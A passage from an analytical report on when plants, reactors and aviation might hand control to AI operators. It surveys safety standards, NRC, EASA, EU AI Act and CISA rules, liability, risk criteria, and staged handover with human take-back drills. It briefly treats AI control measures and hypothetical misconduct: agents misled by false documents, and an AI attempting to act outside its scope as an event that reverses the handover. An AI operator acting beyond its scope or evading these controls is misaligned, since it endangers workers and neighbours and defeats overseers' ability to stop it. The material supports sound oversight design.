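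TR 5469 also sorts AI technology into three classes by how well engineers can assure it. Existing safety standards are enough for the first class, the second needs additional methods, and nobody knows a sufficient set of methods for the third. An LLM agent is more likely to fall into the third class than a small network with a narrow task. But TR 5469 is a technical report and contains no requirements, only information, so a supplier can't use it to certify a product.

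Its successor, TS 22440, will set out requirements in ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 1*, which entered the work programme in May 2024. Part 2 gives guidance, and Part 3 contains worked examples. Part 3 was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on April 11, 2026, so the complete series is unlikely to be ready before 2027.

The new series has much the same scope, but its description adds the use of AI to verify safety functions. ISO/IEC intends the series to apply to all types of AI, with specific details on machine learning. It also covers how security threats can affect safety, which matters for AI agents that an attacker can mislead with a false document.

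### Licensed people at US reactors

The rules for existing US reactors forbid a company from replacing its control room staff with an AI. The NRC defines a senior operator as an individual with a licence to manipulate the controls and direct other licensed operators. Its staffing rule requires at least four licensed people on each shift at a site with one running reactor. Companies that want fewer need an exemption (K&L Gates, *Navigating Nuclear*, 2026).

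New reactors can instead use Part 53, a set of rules that took effect on April 29, 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors*. Under Part 53, a company proposes how many licensed operators it needs and the NRC reviews the proposal.

The US Code of Federal Regulations' *Facility licensee requirements* generally prohibit a nuclear plant's operating company from letting anyone except a licensed operator manipulate equipment that directly affects the reactor's power or nuclear reaction. The code's *General staffing, training, personnel qualifications, and human factors requirements* define every kind of operator as an "individual", and separately define automation as a device or system that accomplishes a task partly or fully. This wording suggests that an AI can't hold an operator's licence but can be part of the plant's automation.

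Part 53 is clearest about automation in load following, where a reactor automatically changes its output to match demand for electricity. The company may allow this if a protection system, an automatic control system or a licensed operator can immediately block any requested change that would threaten safety. Automation may therefore both change the output and determine whether a change is safe, without a person approving each step.

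Part 53 gives people more control in an emergency. A company may depart from its licence conditions if it must act immediately to protect the public and the conditions allow no adequate alternative. A licensed person must approve the action first, so an AI could recommend a departure but not decide on it.

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Facility licensees for self-reliant-mitigation facilities* defines a class of reactor that must meet the safety criteria without human action and whose protection must survive credible human mistakes. Such a reactor seems well suited to an AI operator, but an AI may make different mistakes from a person. A design that tolerates one wrong command an hour might not tolerate one every second, so the company should test for both.

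Even for these reactors, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Defining, fulfilling, and maintaining the role of personnel in ensuring safe operations* requires enough licensed staff to monitor the reactor continually, with somebody responsible at all times. The staff must be able to start a shutdown immediately from wherever they are working. They must also have help from an engineer when neither their procedures nor their training covers a situation. The section also requires displays that directly show whether relief valves are open, which the crew at Three Mile Island didn't have.

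Part 53 therefore permits an AI operator under supervision, if the company can justify the design, and rules out one that nobody supervises.

Rules for microreactors may go further, as the NRC's *Proposed Part 57* would let companies include features for remote or autonomous operation. Power Magazine reports that one licensed operator might oversee a fleet of reactors. That could work if the reactors rarely need intervention, but a fault common to all of them could leave one person handling emergencies across the fleet at the same time.

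To use the proposed rules, a company would have to show that an accident would expose someone at the site boundary to no more than 1 rem of radiation, according to National Law Review's *NRC Proposes New Licensing Framework for Microreactors*. That is about three years of natural background radiation. The reactor could contain at most 10 tonnes of uranium, plutonium and thorium. The NRC took comments until June 15, 2026, and asked specifically about remote and autonomous operation. If it adopts the proposal, the case for autonomy will depend mostly on how little harm these reactors can do rather than on how reliable the AI is.

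The OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency has examined a more modest use, an AI that detects anomalies in live plant data. Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026) describes how regulators, plant companies and technologists worked through a mock safety case for it, in an exercise with no legal force. They suggested tight boundaries to keep the AI within the conditions it was trained for. Where a mistake could be serious, they wanted safeguards beyond an explanation from the AI, such as a rule-based or physics model to check its answer.

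Participants also thought that expectations for AI could be based on what the industry knows about human decision-making. This is a sensible starting point, but estimates of how often operators fail are too uncertain for a precise target.

### Aviation's four levels

EASA (2026) sorts AI by how much it leaves to people:

| Level | What the AI does | Nearest equivalent in a plant |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information, with no link to a decision | A program that tidies up stored sensor data |
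| 1 | Helps a person analyse information or decide | Advice |
| 2 | Decides or acts automatically under human oversight | Action under supervision |
| 3 | Operates with little or no human intervention in real time | Action without supervision |

An AI operator would be at Level 2 or 3. EASA published guidance on Level 2 in March 2024 and proposed a new edition of its guidance in June 2026, but guidance alone doesn't authorise an airline or an air traffic service to use an AI.

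The binding rules are at an earlier stage. On November 10, 2025, EASA published NPA 2025-07, a proposal for detailed specifications on trustworthy AI. Bailey (2025), in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*, reported that a second proposal in 2026 would apply this general framework to the rules for each area of aviation. In September 2026, EASA still described the first as a proposal. Until EASA completes this work, a company can't get approval for an AI just by meeting the new specifications. EASA is also years from deciding on smaller airline crews, so an AI can't yet replace a pilot on an airliner.

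EASA wants the amount of evidence to depend on the risk and on how much people rely on the AI. An AI tool may not need its own qualification if something fully and independently checks its output. A refinery could apply the same principle to an LLM agent, provided its validator didn't depend on the same plant database as the agent.

EASA also warns that putting a human "in the loop" isn't enough, and asks whether the person's role is realistic in abnormal conditions. This is a harder test than many companies set themselves. At the vessel, a supervisor with two minutes to take over would not have a realistic role.

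### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, sets extensive requirements for "high-risk" AI. This includes safety components in road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. An AI at a power station could therefore be high-risk, but refineries and chemical works aren't on the list. An AI at the gas vessel might still come under the Act if a supplier sold it as a safety component of pressure equipment that needs an outside safety assessment.

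It's also unclear whether an AI operator is a safety component. The Act defines one as a component that performs a safety function, or whose failure endangers people or property. An AI that runs a power station seems to meet the second condition. But the preamble describes safety components of critical infrastructure as systems that directly protect it and aren't necessary for it to work, such as those that monitor water pressure. A plant can't work without its operator, so read literally, the preamble would exclude an AI operator. The Act would then be stricter with an AI that monitors for dangerous pressure than with one that sets the pressure. A regulator might well reject this reading, but a company could argue for it.

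For high-risk AI, the Act requires a design that people can oversee effectively while it is in use. The people overseeing it must be able to:

- understand what it can and can't do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- interpret its output, and stay aware that they may trust it too much
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output
- stop it in a safe state.

The Act permits an AI operator under human supervision and doesn't require people to approve each action, but supervision that consisted only of reading the log the next day would be hard to defend. The requirement for a safe state is also hard to meet where the process can't simply stop, as in air traffic control or reactor cooling.

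These duties don't apply yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force on July 27, 2026. It moved their start to December 2, 2027 for the listed uses, such as electricity supply, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as pressure equipment (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

Aviation has a separate timetable. Article 108 of the Act amends the EU's main aviation law so that aviation rules will take account of the Act's requirements for high-risk AI. EASA presents NPA 2025-07 as its response to those requirements.

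### Advice from the security agencies

In December 2025, nine agencies from seven countries, including the United States, Australia and Britain, published the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency's (CISA's) *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means the computers and devices that monitor and control physical equipment. The guidance is voluntary, so it neither bans AI operators nor authorizes companies to use them.

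Even so, it advises that AI systems such as LLMs "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions, because they may be unreliable and can make up information. It also advises companies to limit how far AI actively controls equipment without a human in the loop, because a problem can escalate before operators know about it.

The guidance doesn't specify exactly which decisions count as safety decisions. Saving steam during normal operation probably isn't one. But if a company counts the response to a high-pressure alarm as a layer of protection, choosing that response is surely one, even though the shutdown system hasn't acted yet. On this reading, the guidance advises against giving an LLM agent the operator's job during the vessel's ten minutes.

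CISA and its partners associate LLMs mainly with business networks, and predictive machine learning with equipment closer to the process. They prefer that a plant send data out to the AI without giving it lasting access to the plant's network. This suits an AI that only advises, but an AI operator has to send commands back, so it needs a connection that an attacker could try to use.

Most of the other recommendations are practical. The plant should be able to return to conventional automation or manual control, with a limit set beforehand on how poor the AI's performance can get before that happens. The plant's logs should distinguish the AI's actions from those of people and other machines. Operators should practise checking the AI's output against other sensors, or by going to look at the equipment.

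Companies should also compare an AI's false alarm rate with how often real faults occur. If one check in 10,000 finds a real fault, and the AI wrongly reports a fault in 1% of the others, operators will get about 100 false alarms for every real one and would soon stop believing the AI.

### Who answers for an accident

None of these rules makes an AI legally responsible for an accident. CISA and its partners state that "humans are responsible for functional safety", but that statement doesn't specify which humans are responsible.

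The company that runs the plant is usually the first to be held responsible for an accident. Laws on chemical accidents put the duty to prevent them on the company, and buying an AI from someone else doesn't remove it. Nuclear liability law generally makes the company running the reactor responsible for compensating the public, whoever caused the accident. This helps victims, who don't have to work out whether the cause was the AI, a sensor or a tired supervisor.

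Suppliers are becoming easier to sue in Europe. The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products that reach the market after December 9, 2026, and counts software, including AI, as a product. Someone injured by a defective product can claim from the manufacturer without proving negligence, and the manufacturer can be liable for a defect that a later update introduces. The directive doesn't cover damage to property used only for business. A neighbour injured when the gas vessel bursts could therefore claim from the AI's supplier under the directive, but the plant's owner would need another claim, probably under its contract, to recover the cost of the vessel.

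Under the EU AI Act, a plant operator that substantially changes a high-risk AI system can take on the supplier's duties. The contract should therefore settle who may change the agent's instructions, who tests each update and who can refuse it. CISA recommends that vendors tell customers if they find signs that the AI can give bad advice or take the wrong action.

The supervising operator is in the weakest position. An employer usually has to pay for its employees' mistakes at work, but an operator can still lose a job or a licence and, in serious cases, may be prosecuted. Investigators may focus on the operator's failure to press the stop button even when there was too little time to take over, which means the company had given the operator an impossible job. A fair inquiry would look at how much time the operator had, what the screen showed and whether the operator had clear authority to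 stop the AI.

One of EASA's questions for regulators is who remains responsible for a decision under advanced automation, but EASA doesn't answer it. The nuclear exercise raised the related problem that some legal responsibility might shift towards a regulator that also receives live data from the plant, since people could ask why it didn't act on a warning it had seen.

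## When is it acceptable to hand over control?

A handover can comply with every rule and still leave people at more risk than before, so a company needs its own standard for how safe the plant must be with an AI operator. The company could require the AI to be as safe as the current crew, clearly safer, or as safe as is reasonably practicable. It could also judge the people and the AI as a team, and hand over a task only if doing so makes the team safer than the crew alone.

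### What to compare the AI with

If an AI's mistakes are no more frequent or serious than the present crew's, the plant's neighbours are no worse off. That standard seems fair, but it is hard to apply because companies rarely know how safe their crews are. Two analysts' estimates for the operator at the gas vessel could differ ninefold, so an AI could match one estimate and still be far worse than the real crew. The standard is also easiest to meet where the crew is badly trained.

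Requiring the AI to be clearly safer than the crew leaves room for errors in the estimates of both their mistake rates. But a bigger margin takes longer to prove. By the rule of three, it takes four times as many hours to show that the AI's mistake rate is at most a quarter of the crew's as to show that it is no higher. Meanwhile, the crew keeps making mistakes that the AI might have prevented.

British law instead requires a company to reduce a risk until it is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). *Automation criterion for Small Modular Reactors* (Mascherona, Puisa and colleagues, 2025) explains that the company must keep adding reasonable precautions until the cost of the next one would be grossly out of proportion to its benefit. Suppose an accident at the vessel would cost $10 million, including the harm to people. Giving the shutdown system its own sensor cuts the accident rate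 from 0.006 to 0.001 a year, which is worth $50,000 a year. If the sensor costs $20,000 a year, the company has to fit it, even if the AI is already safer than the crew. It needn't spend $2 million a year on a further precaution worth $5,000.

The strength of this test is that outperforming a poor crew isn't enough to pass it. However, a plant can pass while its risk is still high if every further precaution is very expensive. Mascherona and colleagues therefore add that the risk must be tolerable. Nuclear companies normally show this by calculating the risk and comparing it with numerical limits. This calculation again raises the problem of measuring how reliable the AI is.

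Judging people and AI as a team tests the arrangement that will run the plant, and they may catch each other's mistakes. But a team can do worse than its better member. In Kim's tests, LLMs that saw a diagnostic program's answer were right less often than the program alone. A team's performance can also decline as the people lose practice, so a company would have to keep testing it.

A company could combine these by treating the crew's performance on each kind of hazard as the minimum, then adding whatever precautions are reasonably practicable.

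### The cost of waiting

A very demanding standard can lead to more deaths if it delays a machine that is already safer than people. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes a model of this by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves. In one scenario, driverless cars go on sale in the United States in 2020, when they are 10% safer than the average driver, and become about 90% safer by 2035. In another, regulators insist on nearly perfect cars, which arrive in 2040. By 2070, the early cars save 1.1 million lives and the late ones 580,000.

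Kalra and Groves modelled 500 scenarios for the introduction of self-driving cars. Introducing the cars early saved more lives than waiting over the long term in every scenario, and over the short term in most. The model assumes that the cars improve through use, so delaying their introduction also delays the improvement.

The argument against waiting for a better AI is weaker for plants than for cars, partly because road deaths are so common. More than 37,000 people died on US roads in 2016, so even a slightly safer driver would save many lives. By comparison, if 100 gas vessels each have 0.001 accidents a year, they have 0.1 a year between them. An AI that was 10% safer would prevent 0.01 accidents a year, so waiting 20 years for a better one would allow 0.2 more accidents. But if the AI turned out to cause ten times as many demands on the shutdown system, there would be 0.9 extra accidents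 a year, which would cancel the 20-year gain in less than three months.

If these were the only two possibilities, the company would have to be about 99% sure of the good one before an early start made sense. That threshold is a little too strict, because the company would presumably notice the extra demands and switch the AI off. The case for an early start is much stronger where people often fail now, such as with hazards that develop too fast for them to respond.

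Kalra thinks self-driving cars should probably go on the road when they are somewhere between "just better than average" and "nearly perfect". She doesn't recommend releasing them as soon as they beat the average driver, because a backlash after one crash could stop the whole industry, which might lead to the most deaths of all.

A different reply is that the risk falls on people who didn't choose it. Workers can refuse the job, though that is hard in a town with one refinery, and neighbours don't have that option. The savings go mainly to the company. Total expected deaths can fall while the neighbours' risk rises. Suppose a plant has fewer small fires under AI control than under the crew, but more large gas releases. Expected deaths fall from 0.010 to 0.006 a year among workers but triple from 0.001 to 0.003 among neighbours.

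This is a good reason to calculate the risk to each group separately, and to get a group's agreement before making it less safe for another group's benefit. It doesn't justify keeping a human crew regardless of its record, because the neighbours didn't choose the crew's mistakes either.

### Which hazards should the AI act on?

The best arrangement may differ from one hazard to the next. Venger and Dozortsev (2023), in *Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, simulated an operator who gets warnings from an imperfect AI. The state of the process changes at each step according to

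$$X_i=\max(0,\;0.99\,X_{i-1}+b\,z_i),$$

where $z_i$ is a random number with a standard normal distribution, and a disaster happens if $X$ passes 100. A larger $b$ makes threats more frequent and more sudden. The AI looks two steps ahead, but in 30% of cases it gives a warning whatever the process is doing. The operator sees $X$ only roughly. After a warning, the operator lets the process continue if $X$ seems to be below one threshold, stops it above a second threshold, and in between waits one step to check.

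In a fairly calm process, with an AI that missed no threats and an operator who could read $X$ accurately, the best thresholds were 75 and 85. When Venger and Dozortsev made threats almost twice as common, let the AI miss 20% of them, and made the operator's readings less accurate, the best thresholds fell to 60 and 70. When checking became expensive, the best policy was to skip it and stop the process above 65.

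In the more dangerous process, the operator had to act on their own readings as well as the AI's warnings to stay within the permitted 0.05 disasters per 1,000 steps. An operator who acted only on warnings had 0.11, even with the most cautious thresholds. The limit is a rough filter, since 0.05 means ten disasters in the 200 simulated runs and one policy was rejected for having 13.

Venger and Dozortsev conclude that the best policy depends on how fast the hazard develops and on how often the AI misses threats or gives false alarms. This is plausible, but their two scenarios differ in several ways and both keep false alarms at 30%, so comparing them can't separate these effects. Because a human makes every decision in their model, their results can suggest how an operator should treat an AI's warnings, but they don't show whether the AI should have the authority to act.

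*Human versus automation in responding to failures* deals with that choice directly, by comparing the expected costs of leaving the job to a person and to a machine. In a simple version of the rule, the AI should act on a given kind of hazard if

$$N\,(m_{\text{people}}-m_{\text{AI}})\,C_{\text{miss}}>(F_{\text{AI}}-F_{\text{people}})\,C_{\text{false}},$$

where $N$ is the number of such hazards a year, $m$ the share that each misses, $F$ the number of false shutdowns each causes in a year, and $C$ the cost of each kind of mistake.

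Suppose a plant has two hazards a year, one fast and one slow. People miss 10% of the fast ones, because they run out of time, and 1% of the slow ones. The AI misses 2% of both. Ignoring false shutdowns for now, the expected number of missed hazards a year is:

| Who acts | Fast | Slow | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People on both | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| AI on both | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| People on fast, AI on slow | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.12 |
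| AI on fast, people on slow | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.03 |

The AI should therefore act on the fast hazards and people on the slow ones. At this plant, that division would lead to about one missed hazard every 33 years, compared with one every nine years if people handled all the hazards and one every 25 years if the AI did.

False shutdowns can change whether handing over control saves money. If a missed hazard costs $1 million on average, because the shutdown system usually catches it, letting the AI act on fast hazards saves $0.08\times\$1$ million, or $80,000 a year. But if a false shutdown costs $200,000 and the AI causes one more a year than people do, the plant loses $120,000 a year overall. Engineers might then accept more missed hazards in exchange for far fewer false shutdowns by making the AI wait until a second sensor agrees. If that cut the extra false shutdowns to one every ten years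 but raised the AI's misses to 4%, the plant would save $40,000 a year compared with leaving people in control.

The $1 million includes a dollar value for injuries, which the neighbours might well set higher than the company would. At $5 million per missed hazard, the original AI would be worth having despite its extra shutdown, because it would save $400,000 a year and cost $200,000.

The same fault, such as the stuck inlet valve, can develop at different speeds, so "fast" has to mean that the crew has too little time left to respond. The AI could take over whenever the time left is shorter than the crew has needed in drills. But if a fixed trip can deal with a fast hazard, the plant should use the trip, because a trip is much easier to prove reliable than an AI.

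The case for leaving the slow hazards to people is less certain. Missing 2% of them instead of 1% would add one miss in a hundred years, a difference the operators could never confirm from the plant's own record. But handling these hazards keeps the crew in practice for when the AI is switched off.

### A criterion for sharing control

If people and an AI share the work, control will sometimes have to pass between them. Mascherona and colleagues, engineers at the consultancy Mott MacDonald, say the essential criterion for a high level of automation in small nuclear reactors is that a company can show that control can pass in either direction with acceptable risk.

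At Arkansas Nuclear One in 2010, staff didn't fully complete a switch from automatic to manual control of the reactor's rods, and the power rose too far within about 40 seconds. No AI was involved, but an incomplete transfer involving an AI could be as dangerous.

To meet the criterion, a company would first look for everything that could go wrong in a transfer of control, then apply recognised good practice and add safety margins for the causes it missed. If necessary, it would also calculate the remaining risk. Mascherona and colleagues list many possible failures. The AI may ask for help too late, or a person may take over before understanding the plant's state. A person may also make things worse by taking over during a critical phase that only the AI can control safely.

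The criterion works well on some of the cases in earlier sections. Air France 447's arrangement would not have met it, because the autopilot handed over to pilots who weren't ready. A plan that relied on a supervisor to take over the vessel in two minutes wouldn't meet it either. At Yokkaichi, applying the criterion would have drawn attention to the operators who phoned to ask whether they could stop the AI.

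It does less well on an AI that makes a mistake without anyone noticing. If $n$ transfers happen each year and each has a chance $q$ of causing an accident, the plant's accident rate is

$$r=r_{\text{AI}}+r_{\text{people}}+nq,$$

where the first two terms are the accidents that happen while each is in control. The criterion deals mainly with $nq$. Every transfer could go perfectly and a pipe that the AI ran too cold could still crack, if nobody had listed low temperature as a reason to take over.

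Mascherona and colleagues assume that the AI is suitable for the job and rule out full autonomy. They suggest trying their criterion on automated reactor start-up, but haven't applied it to a real plant. It seems best to require safe transfer wherever the plant relies on people to take over, and to require separate evidence that the AI is suitable.

### Public trust and who gets the blame

The public may not accept an AI operator even if engineers do. In *Public trust and blame attribution in human-AI interactions* (2025), Mei, Cannon and colleagues asked a nationally representative sample of 988 people in the UK to rate their trust in human and AI air traffic controllers on a ten-point scale. Trust in the AI was 2.5 points lower on average. People trusted a human controller whose mistake had been corrected more than an AI that hadn't made one.

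A separate and less representative sample of 301 people said how safe an AI controller would have to be before they would fly with it. On average, they wanted it to be safer than about 75% of human controllers. They also wanted it to prevent about 74% of the incidents that average controllers cause, which would make it almost four times as safe. The public therefore seems to favour the "clearly safer" standard, by a wide margin.

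This is useful evidence, but it comes from short descriptions of imaginary systems. Unlike passengers, who can decide not to fly, a refinery's neighbours can't easily move. Project Bluebird, which is developing AI controllers, was the survey's main funder. Popularity also doesn't measure safety, since people could trust a dangerous AI or reject a safe one.

The results on blame are more worrying for anyone who supervises an AI. Respondents generally blamed the AI more than the human, but they blamed the human more when the AI acted under human supervision and the supervisor failed to correct its mistake. That may be fair if the supervisor had time to act, but the description didn't make clear whether they did.

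Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that people often blame the nearest human operator for a failure the operator had little power to prevent. The operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the driver. Two weeks after the Three Mile Island accident, a front-page headline in the *Los Angeles Times* attributed it mainly to human error, although the control room had given the crew misleading information.

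Elish finds a similar problem in how regulators certify autopilots. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. If the pilot then fails, as on Air France 447, the certificate doesn't cover what went wrong between the autopilot and the pilot, and only the pilot appears to have failed.

In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Its software failed to recognise her as a pedestrian, and the car's built-in emergency braking was off. Even so, the local police chief soon suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges. The driver may have been looking at her phone, so she may have been partly to blame. But Elish questions whether it was reasonable to expect anyone to watch a car drive itself and then step in at the last moment.

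Operators don't always get the blame. Elish's counterexample is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. Press reports blamed the computer, partly because investigators had already spent months on the causes and the technicians could not see the fault. Elish writes about public perceptions rather than legal liability, but perceptions can influence investigators and courts.

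A company can test whether its supervisors are able to take back control from the AI by running drills at the speed of real faults, with ordinary staff at the end of a shift. If the supervisors usually fail, the company shouldn't name them as a safeguard in its safety case or blame them after an accident. It should also keep the drill results so that an investigator can see what it knew.

### Handing over in stages

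A company doesn't have to decide everything at once. It can give the AI a little authority, see what happens and then give it more. At the gas vessel, the stages might be:

| Stage | What the AI may do | Evidence needed to begin | Events that reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | Suggest slowing the compressor | Good results on simulated faults chosen by outsiders, with the crew tested on the same faults | Invented readings, or more false warnings than the agreed limit |
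| Shadow mode | Choose commands that the plant records but doesn't carry out | Advice that operators checked and found sound, including during upsets | A dangerous choice, or a data fault that the AI didn't notice |
| Limited action | Slow the compressor by up to 20% when the crew has too little time | No dangerous choices in shadow mode, proof that it beats the crew on fast hazards, and successful take-back drills | An attempt to act outside its scope, a failed drill, or a demand on the shutdown system that it caused |
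| Wider action | Also move the outlet valve and respond to some slower faults | No increase in demands across many similar plants, and a crew that can still run the unit alone | Any of the events above, or a rise in demands at another plant with the same AI |

The advice stage comes before shadow mode because it lets operators quickly point out the AI's obvious mistakes. But their decisions during that stage aren't independent, because they have seen what the AI recommends. In shadow mode, the AI's choices are hidden from them, which makes the comparison fairer. The AI also has to choose whole sequences of commands without a person weeding out the bad ones.

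Gathering the evidence for limited action doesn't have to take decades, because the AI only has to beat people at something they do badly. If people miss 10% of fast hazards, the company might ask for proof that the AI misses fewer than 5%. Sixty simulated hazards with no misses would be enough, but an AI that really misses 2% would pass that test only 30% of the time. A test with 200 hazards that allowed up to four misses would support the same claim, and the same AI would pass it 63% of the time. Both tests depend on the simulator being realistic.

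Wider action needs much more evidence. If a plant has one demand on its safety system in ten years, its operators can't tell from the plant's own record whether the AI has made demands more common. They would need results from many similar plants running the same version of the AI. Without those results, the AI should probably stay at limited action.

After a software update, the AI should return to shadow mode until engineers have compared the old and new versions on the same situations. It should also return to shadow mode after a change to the plant, such as a bigger compressor. Losing experienced operators can be another reason to go back, because the remaining crew may no longer be able to take over.

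Before handing over control, the company should write down which events would require reversing the handover, and give the decision to reverse it to someone who isn't responsible for production. Otherwise, after a year of lower steam bills, managers will find reasons not to count a particular incident.

Switching off the AI in the middle of an upset could hand control of the vessel to an operator who doesn't yet know what is wrong, a failure that Mascherona and colleagues list. If the vessel is steady, the operator can take over after a proper briefing. If it isn't, the ordinary control loops should take over first, with the shutdown system ready to act if they can't hold the pressure.
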